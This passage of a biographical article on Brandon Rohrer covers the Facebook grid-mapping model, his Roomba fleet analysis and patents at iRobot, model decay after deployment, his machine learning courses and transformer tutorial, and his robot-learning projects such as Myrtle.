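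Facebook reported that the model's paths came within one kilometre of known grid locations about 70% of the time. As worded, this figure covers only the lines the model drew, not the real lines it missed. The model may leave out an entire branch of the grid if a settlement has only a few buildings, trees hide it, or its line no longer carries power. The most common error, choosing the wrong one of two equally reasonable routes, was less serious. Some predicted lines led to settlements that did not appear in the ground measurements. These lines could be mistakes or extensions too new for the official maps.

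The model also counts every settlement with detectable light as on the grid and every dark one as off it. At 2 a.m. most of the light comes from outdoor lamps left on all night, so the model misses villages that have household electricity but no street lights, and wrongly includes towns that run their lamps on generators. The third step can also fail, because a gas flare at an oil well can burn in one place for years. Facebook suggested correcting such errors with local data, such as Nigeria's records of which schools have electricity.

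The team tried adding elevation, slope and railways and found no significant benefit, so it left them out. The crop model followed the same procedure, in which a new variable was added only if it proved useful.

energydata.info's *Medium-Voltage Distribution (Predictive)* (2019) has the results for Malawi, Nigeria, Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Côte d'Ivoire and Zambia. The files give a point about every 40 metres along each line, which is far finer than the model's accuracy and could mislead someone who looks only at the coordinates. Kontur's *Medium-voltage powerlines distribution (predictive)* reuses the six-country data as a map layer.

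The open-source tool gridfinder adapted the method to nearly the whole world, taking roads and existing power lines from the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap. Gridfinder gives a square with a motorway a weight of 0.10 and a square without a road a weight of 1.00, then looks for the route with the lowest total. A 40-square detour along a motorway, which totals 4, therefore beats a straight line across ten roadless squares, which totals 10. Gridfinder's developers compared its results with real networks in 14 countries and reported 75% accuracy, but they scored it on squares 15 kilometres wide, so the figure does not show an improvement on Facebook's 70% within one kilometre.

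### Faults in a fleet of vacuum cleaners

Rohrer said he would have left Facebook only for the chance to work full time with robots. Angela Bassa, who was building iRobot's data science team, persuaded him to join. He joked that a researcher in a robotics laboratory can write a thesis about getting one machine to do the same thing three or four times in a row. iRobot, by contrast, had about 30 million nearly identical machines in people's homes.

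Owners can choose whether to connect a Roomba to Wi-Fi, and only connected robots upload summaries of their activity. If a robot gets stuck, for instance, the summary records where it got stuck and what it was doing just before. Rohrer searched these summaries for places where the robots had trouble, while other teams wrote the navigation software.

The records arrived as a table with one event per row, which made it hard to see what was going on. Rohrer picked the two or three columns relevant to his question and plotted them by position with the Python library Matplotlib. He sometimes turned the plots into a video to show how events unfolded over time. He had learned this method from Hogan at MIT, and he considered the visualizations his biggest contribution at iRobot up to February 2020. Colleagues who knew the data well would look at a plot and find that it confirmed something they had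 long suspected.

He used no deep learning for this work. The robots navigated by the corners of the room, using cameras that pointed upward, but they did not send him the images, so he had none to train on. He also had so many robots that simple methods could find subtle patterns. For example, if 5% of cleaning runs normally end with a stuck robot, a software change might raise the rate to 5.1%. With 36 runs before the change and 36 after, chance alone typically shifts the difference by about five percentage points, far more than the effect itself. With a million runs on each side, chance shifts it by only about 0.03 points, so an increase of 0.1 is easy to detect. However, homes with connected robots may differ from homes without them, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

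Rohrer said iRobot's default policy was not to collect data, not to keep any it collected, and not to analyse any it kept. The company made exceptions only where the data would improve the owner's experience. This was an employee's account of the policy, and it does not show how well the company followed it.

Two patents show how iRobot could use such records. *Control of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Arora, Foster and colleagues, 2022) lists Rohrer among eight inventors. iRobot filed a provisional application in November 2019, seven months after Rohrer arrived, and the full application in February 2020. The robot logs where its sensors report trouble, and software looks for events of the same type close together and proposes a zone on the map in the owner's phone app. The owner can accept the zone or change its size and shape, and the robot behaves differently when it reaches the zone.

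The two main kinds of zone are keep-out zones, which the robot avoids, and focused clean zones, where it increases its suction or slows down to deal with frequent dirt. The patent's broadest claim concerns a brush that cannot turn. Two other claims also cover a wheel that drops or slips, a robot wedged under furniture and a robot that cannot find its way out. One of these two includes the distance from the charging dock as a factor, and the other requires a keep-out zone to leave a usable path between the areas on either side, so that the zone doesn't shut the robot out of a room.

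Under the patent's narrower claims, the software may require at least three events, from at least two cleaning runs, over at least three months. If a brush jams three times at nearly the same spot beside a fringed rug, the app could suggest keeping the robot away from that spot. The software counts events and measures distances, which fits Rohrer's account of his own methods, although the patent does not list each inventor's contribution.

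*Control of autonomous mobile robots* (Arora, Foster and colleagues, 2025), a patent iRobot applied for in September 2022, covers the same general method and has the same inventors and an identical abstract. According to iRobot's *What are Keep-Out Zones?*, the company's app gives customers a recommendation of this kind, suggesting a keep-out zone if a robot may get stuck in the same area several times.

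### Why deployed models decay

In Rohrer's experience, getting a model to work on a laptop is the easiest part of creating a working service. Someone also has to check incoming requests, block attacks, deliver the answers and handle updates to the underlying software. At iRobot, Rohrer sat beside people who did this work full time, though he did not do it himself.

Machine learning adds two problems of its own. Users send inputs nobody anticipated, by accident or to cause trouble, and the model may return something wrong or offensive. The world also changes after training. Developers usually test a model on held-out data from the same collection they used to train it, so a good score shows that the model works on the world as it was when they collected the data. Rohrer told SuperDataScience that a deployed model will "continually decay", unlike a birdhouse, which a person can build and leave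 in the garden.

His example in the Weights & Biases interview was a weather predictor from 1970, which would probably not be worth much today. It is not a very good example. The physics of weather has not changed since then, and an old forecast would look poor today largely because observations and computers have improved. A predictor that had learned local patterns from past records would lose some accuracy as the climate warmed, but it might still be useful. The example was also hypothetical and not based on any measured loss of accuracy.

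The 2019 power-line maps become less accurate every year because they are based on lights recorded between 2012 and 2016, and countries keep building lines. Facebook wrote in the instructions for the code that it did not expect to modify it, and Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as archived, with the last change in August 2021. Anyone who wants a current map has to run the method again on newer images, which Facebook made possible by publishing a tutorial.

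Rohrer advised assuming that a model will fail, deciding in advance how quickly it must be back in service, and monitoring it closely enough to meet that deadline. A model may also need periodic retraining. Small models are easier to retrain, because re-estimating three parameters takes far less new data than re-estimating several hundred.

He expected people to make the problem worse. He thought business managers distrust a new algorithm until it has a record of good decisions, then quickly come to trust it completely. After 18 successful months, a manager may see no reason for further checks, even if the data scientist has tested only a tiny fraction of the unusual cases. But a good record justifies confidence only while conditions stay much the same, and the model may have drifted during those 18 months.

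### From iRobot to Atlassian

Rohrer left iRobot between 2020 and October 2025. The later patent does not narrow the range, because inventors stay named on an application even if they leave the company. An October 2025 copy of his profile on the social network Bluesky lists Atlassian as his employer and Confluence, its software for writing and sharing documents within a team, as the product he worked on.

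## Online teaching and independent robot-learning projects

From his time at Microsoft onward, Rohrer also taught, and in his spare time he continued the work on general robot controllers that he had begun with BECCA.

### The cheat sheet and the five questions

Rohrer's guides at Microsoft included a cheat sheet for choosing an algorithm and a list of questions machine learning can answer. The cheat sheet was for people with new problems, who could not copy a method that had already worked. In 2020, a SuperDataScience listener asked about an equivalent for neural networks. Rohrer thought it would be very useful but saw an obstacle in researchers' habit of comparing networks on a handful of familiar data sets, which unintentionally specialises their designs to those data sets. He had made much the same complaint about AI research in 2012, when he argued for testing robots on a random sample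 of tasks.

*End-to-End Machine Learning*, an engineer's guide to Rohrer's free lessons, gives the five questions alongside a 49-minute video from 2016, *Data Science for Absolutely Everyone*. Problems from Rohrer's own jobs and courses fit all five:

| Question | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is this A or B? | Classification | Is this heartbeat healthy or irregular? |
| Is this weird? | Anomaly detection | Do robots get stuck unusually often in this spot? |
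| How much or how many? | Regression | How much corn will this field yield? |
| How is it organised? | Clustering | Which words occur in the same surroundings? |
| What should I do next? | Reinforcement learning | Which way should the arm move to reach the block? |

The first two questions overlap, since "normal or weird" is a choice between A and B, but they need different data. A classifier learns from examples of both kinds, while an anomaly detector may be trained only on normal cases. The list also applies to newer systems such as language models, since picking the next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands is an "A or B?" question with many more options.

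### Videos on neural networks

Rohrer's YouTube channel had more than 50,000 followers in February 2020. Kirill Eremenko, the host of SuperDataScience, first came across him at a data science conference in about May 2017. Eremenko remembered some 150 people sitting on the floor and standing along the walls of a room meant for about 50.

These numbers measure interest rather than learning, but at least one programmer followed the material closely enough to hand-build a copy of the example network in Rohrer's video on deep neural networks. The programmer used this copy, which is in the software catalogue pkg.go.dev, to check that a library called jnet behaved as the theory predicts.

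Rohrer told SuperDataScience that he did not want to compete for views and clicks. He wrote or filmed whatever interested or confused him that week, hoping to make neural networks feel less mysterious, and assembled the online school once he had enough material. He also said he had never implemented a convolutional neural network, the type most associated with images, but planned to build one for a coming video. Two of the school's courses later included building one.

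### Thirteen courses

The school had 13 numbered courses, which start with installing Python and end with networks that classify pictures. End-to-End Machine Learning, Rohrer's own site, describes what learners make in most of them:

| Course | Subject | Project |
|---|---|---|
| 111, 112 | Setting up Python on a Mac or Windows | A first program |
| 201 | Python for beginners | A clock, a timer and a stopwatch |
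| 211 | Decision trees | A subway commute planner using live transit data |
| 212 | Time series | A weather predictor |
| 213 | Polynomial regression | A model of data on dog breeds |
| 221 | k-nearest neighbours | Predictions on several data sets |
| 311 | Visualisation | A diagram of a neural network |
| 312 | Neural network framework | A framework written from scratch |
| 313 | Advanced neural network methods | The same framework, extended and run on images from Mars |
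| 314 | Neural network optimisation | A compressor for images of the Martian surface |
| 321 | Convolution in one dimension | A heartbeat classifier |
| 322 | Convolution in two dimensions | Classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs |

Rohrer's course *212. Time-Series Analysis* starts with a question about a trip to the beach and ends with a program to answer it, which he says will estimate the high temperature three days ahead. The lesson list in End-to-End Machine Learning's *Find the autocorrelation* has 20 videos in four stages, totaling about 110 minutes.

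In the first stage, learners sharpen the question, download a century of weather records and inspect them. They mark the missing readings, then replace them with estimates. The second stage looks for patterns using autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series resembles a copy of itself shifted by k days:

ρ(k) = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) ÷ Σ(xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the temperature on day t and x̄ is the average. Temperatures resemble those of a few days earlier, and also those of a year earlier because of the seasons. The third stage separates these two effects. Learners estimate the normal temperature S for each day of the year, subtract it, and use what remains, r, to predict the next few days. In its simplest form, the forecast is

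forecast for day t + 3 = S(t + 3) + b·r(t)

where linear regression finds b. Suppose Saturday's normal high is 24°C, today is 5 degrees warmer than normal and b is 0.3. The forecast for Saturday is then 25.5°C.

In the last stage, learners choose a rule for deciding from the forecast whether to go, write tests and finish with a module called "buy_tickets". If the forecast is typically off by 3 degrees, with bell-shaped errors, a visitor who wants at least 27°C has about a 31% chance of getting it. Whether that chance justifies buying a ticket depends on the ticket's price and how much the visitor minds a cool day.

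Getting and cleaning the data takes 39 of the 110 minutes and building the model takes 22, which fits Rohrer's view that choosing a model is not the hardest part of data science. One learner quoted on the course page singled out his insistence on plotting both raw and processed data to catch errors, a practice Hogan had taught him at MIT. A drawback of the long record is that if S gives all hundred years equal weight, it will be too cool for a place that has warmed since the early records.

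### Building a network by hand

Rohrer took more than a year to make Course 312. According to End-to-End Machine Learning's *312. Build a Neural Network Framework*, the course has 28 coding exercises. In each, Rohrer explains the principle and lists the goals, and learners write the code themselves. He then goes through his own solution line by line.

They begin with toy images of two by two pixels. If each pixel is simply on or off, only 16 such images exist, few enough to check the program's answers by hand. Learners then build a network, which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights in successive layers, and train it by changing each weight w according to

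new w = w − η·∂E/∂w

where E is the network's error and η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation calculates the derivative, the amount by which the error would change with a small change in that weight. Professional frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow do this automatically, so a person can use them for a long time without seeing it happen.

The later courses use Cottonwood, Rohrer's own teaching framework, which apparently grew out of this exercise. Users are free to copy and alter it, and kandi's *cottonwood* says it is "meant to be tweaked." Rohrer also published finished case studies as code, without videos, for people to study, teach from or turn into products. End-to-End Machine Learning's *Cottonwood Code Map* warns that Cottonwood was "evolving rapidly" and lists its parts as of version 8, so newer versions might not match the code in the recorded lessons.

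In End-to-End Machine Learning's *321. Convolutional Neural Networks in One Dimension*, Rohrer extends Cottonwood to convolution, which slides a short pattern of weights, the kernel, along a signal:

yᵢ = Σⱼ kⱼ·xᵢ₋ⱼ

One lesson is titled "Convolution copies the kernel" because a copy of the kernel appears wherever the signal has a spike. For example, if the signal is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the kernel is 1, 2, 3, the output is 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. The same few weights can therefore respond to a feature wherever it occurs in a heartbeat recording. Rohrer starts with one dimension because the sums are short enough to write out in full, and moves to images in course 322.

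### From word tables to attention

Rohrer put off studying transformers, the networks behind modern language models, for a few years before writing a tutorial on them. The tutorial begins with a much older idea, a table showing which words tend to follow a given word.

His first example has three commands, "Show me my directories please" and the same sentence with "files" or "photos". Every word except "my" can be followed by only one word. After "my", his table of next-word probabilities gives "photos" 0.5, "files" 0.3 and "directories" 0.2. Rohrer writes each word as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one in that word's position. He looks up a word's row by multiplying its vector by the table, which is a matrix.

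One word is often not enough to predict the next. A table with a row for every pair of consecutive words predicts better, but a vocabulary of N words then needs N² rows, and looking back eight words needs N⁸. Rohrer illustrates the problem with two commands to check a log and see whether something ran. The word after "ran" is "please" if the log is for a program and "down" if it is for a battery.

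In Rohrer's two example sentences, the word that determines what follows "ran" comes much earlier. Rohrer therefore pairs "ran" with each earlier word and has every pair vote on the next word. Eight of the earlier words occur in both sentences, so their pairs each give half a vote to "please" and half to "down". In the first sentence, "program" adds one vote for "please", which wins by only 5 to 4. Masking the eight uninformative pairs changes the result to 1 to 0. This selective masking is Rohrer's first account of attention.

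The remaining steps turn this picture into something a computer can learn. With 50,000 words, a table from every word pair to every possible next word would have 125 trillion entries. Embeddings avoid this by giving each word a position in a much smaller space, 512 numbers in the original transformer, with similar words close together. What the network learns about one word then carries over to its neighbours. Attention becomes

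softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d)·V

where each row of Q represents what a position in the text is looking for, each row of K what a position offers for matching, and each row of V the information it passes on. The number d is the length of a row of K. Softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to one, so the mask is no longer simply on or off.

Rohrer corrects his simplified account of transformers as he goes. For example, he points out that the layer after attention can combine three words as well as two, so a transformer is more than a table of pairs. He makes a technical error in explaining how to keep the network from using later words. He describes multiplying the scores by a mask that sets some of them to negative infinity, but multiplying by ones and zeros cannot do that. Programs normally add negative infinity to the scores for later words, or replace those scores with it,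 and softmax then gives those words zero weight.

The reading list *A Few of My Favorite Transformer Tutorials* praises Rohrer for presenting attention as a variable look back that needs few parameters. It also calls his explanation of positional encoding, the method of marking word order, lucid. Rohrer admitted in the tutorial that he was still developing a sense of why it works.

### What became of the school

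The courses became cheaper over time. The page for course 212 lists the whole catalogue at $9 a month, and the page for course 312 lists it at a one-time payment of $20. By May 2024, Rohrer charged nothing for individual courses and $20 for the full set, with an optional $3 payment to sponsor a student.

Rohrer then announced on his site that the courses would come down on 1 March 2025. In July 2026, however, his catalogue on Teachable, the company that hosted the school, still listed all 13 courses, and the full set was now free as well. In August 2026, End-to-End Machine Learning's lesson page *3.10 Reports* was locked to visitors but still had an enrolment prompt. These pages do not prove that a new learner could still enrol or get help. Some of the teaching was also available elsewhere. Class Central's *Convolution in Two Dimensions* lists lessons from course 322 as a series of videos.

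Rohrer's courses required a lot of work from learners. Someone who only needs a working image classifier can build one with a standard framework in a few dozen lines of code, without doing 28 exercises on how the framework works. The comments on the course pages come from people who liked the slow approach, but sales pages rarely include critical comments. One commenter, who took course 312, had already learned the mathematics at school and wanted to see how the pieces fit together. The courses may have suited learners like that best.

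### A robot as smart as a dog

*How to Train Your Robot* is Rohrer's unfinished book on robotics, machine learning and software engineering. In the first chapter, *Can't Artificial Intelligence Already Do That?*, Rohrer (2022) invites the reader to help create a robot as smart as his dog. By September 2025 he had listed 13 chapters and marked five as in progress.

Much of the book is about the software a robot needs before it can learn anything. Early chapters cover keeping time, passing messages between programs, simulating the physical world and making code run faster. Later ones present the parts of a learning controller, which divide the work much as BECCA did at Sandia:

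- **BucketTree**, as its name suggests, sorts continuous readings into ranges. An angle of 31.7° might go into a bucket for angles from 30° to 40°.
- **Ziptie** creates features without labelled examples. It bundles signals that are often active together, as a person might tie cables together, and the bundles can serve as inputs to larger ones.
- **Naive Cartographer** learns what actions lead to and which of them bring reward.
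- **Myrtle** is the test bench that connects a learning program to a world and records how much reward it collects.

Ziptie continues Rohrer's work on the feature creator, which he had tried on photographs and radio sound at Sandia. The book's chapter on Ziptie comes between one on taking sound apart and one on putting it back together.

Naive Cartographer treats the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. If a learner knows the probability P of each next state and the reward R for each action, the value V of a state is

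V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)]

Here s′ is a possible next state and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. Because P and R are separate, changing the goal leaves the model of the world in P intact, just as it left BECCA's stored sequences intact. The weak point is the assumption that the current state contains enough information to predict the next one. If a pendulum's state includes its angle but not its speed, the same torque can have opposite results, and no amount of experience will make the predictions reliable.

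### Learning while the world keeps moving

Most simulations for reinforcement learning wait until the learner has chosen an action, but Myrtle runs the world and the learner as separate processes. According to PyPI's *Myrtle*, the world advances at a fixed pace whether or not the learner is ready. If the world updates every eighth of a second and a program takes 0.3 seconds to decide, two updates arrive before it has chosen an action. The program has to handle both updates, and the world has to handle receiving no command. This puts slow algorithms at a disadvantage, as it would on a real robot.

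Myrtle also allows several rewards at once, any of which may be missing at a given moment. Rohrer believed having more than one reward was unique to this framework. That is doubtful, because researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning also use several rewards. Allowing for missing rewards is more unusual, and it matters in practice. Suppose one action always earns 1 but the program receives that reward only 60% of the time, while another earns 0.8 and the program always receives it. If the program counts missing rewards as zero, it will value the first action at 0.6 and choose the second, which earns less.

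The worlds supplied with Myrtle are all variants of the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with different payouts. In one, the payouts change partway through. In another, the machines swap places at every step and the sensors report the new order. These worlds are good tests for basic errors, but pulling one arm does not affect the possible payout of the next pull, so a program can do well without planning ahead. The supplied learning programs range from random choice to Q-learning and serve as baselines.

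A simulated pendulum is a harder test, because each push affects where the pendulum will be later. In Rohrer's demonstration, the controller chooses one of 13 torques, each action lasts an eighth of a second and the maximum reward is 2. Dividing angle into 36 ranges and speed into 20 gives 720 states and 9,360 combinations of state and torque. A controller that learned each combination separately would need almost 20 minutes to try them all once, and more than three hours to try them all ten times, even if it could move the pendulum instantly to each state it needed to try.

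A score close to 2 would show that a controller can handle delayed consequences in a small world, but it would be little evidence of progress toward a robot as smart as a dog. The pendulum's state consists of two numbers, angle and speed, so a feature creator has almost nothing to discover, whereas the simulated arm at Sandia had thousands of input channels. The simulated pendulum also has no worn joints or faulty sensors, and balancing it is a single task. The same pendulum could easily be used to test how a controller adapts to changing goals, by reversing the reward after training and timing how long the controller takes to adjust.
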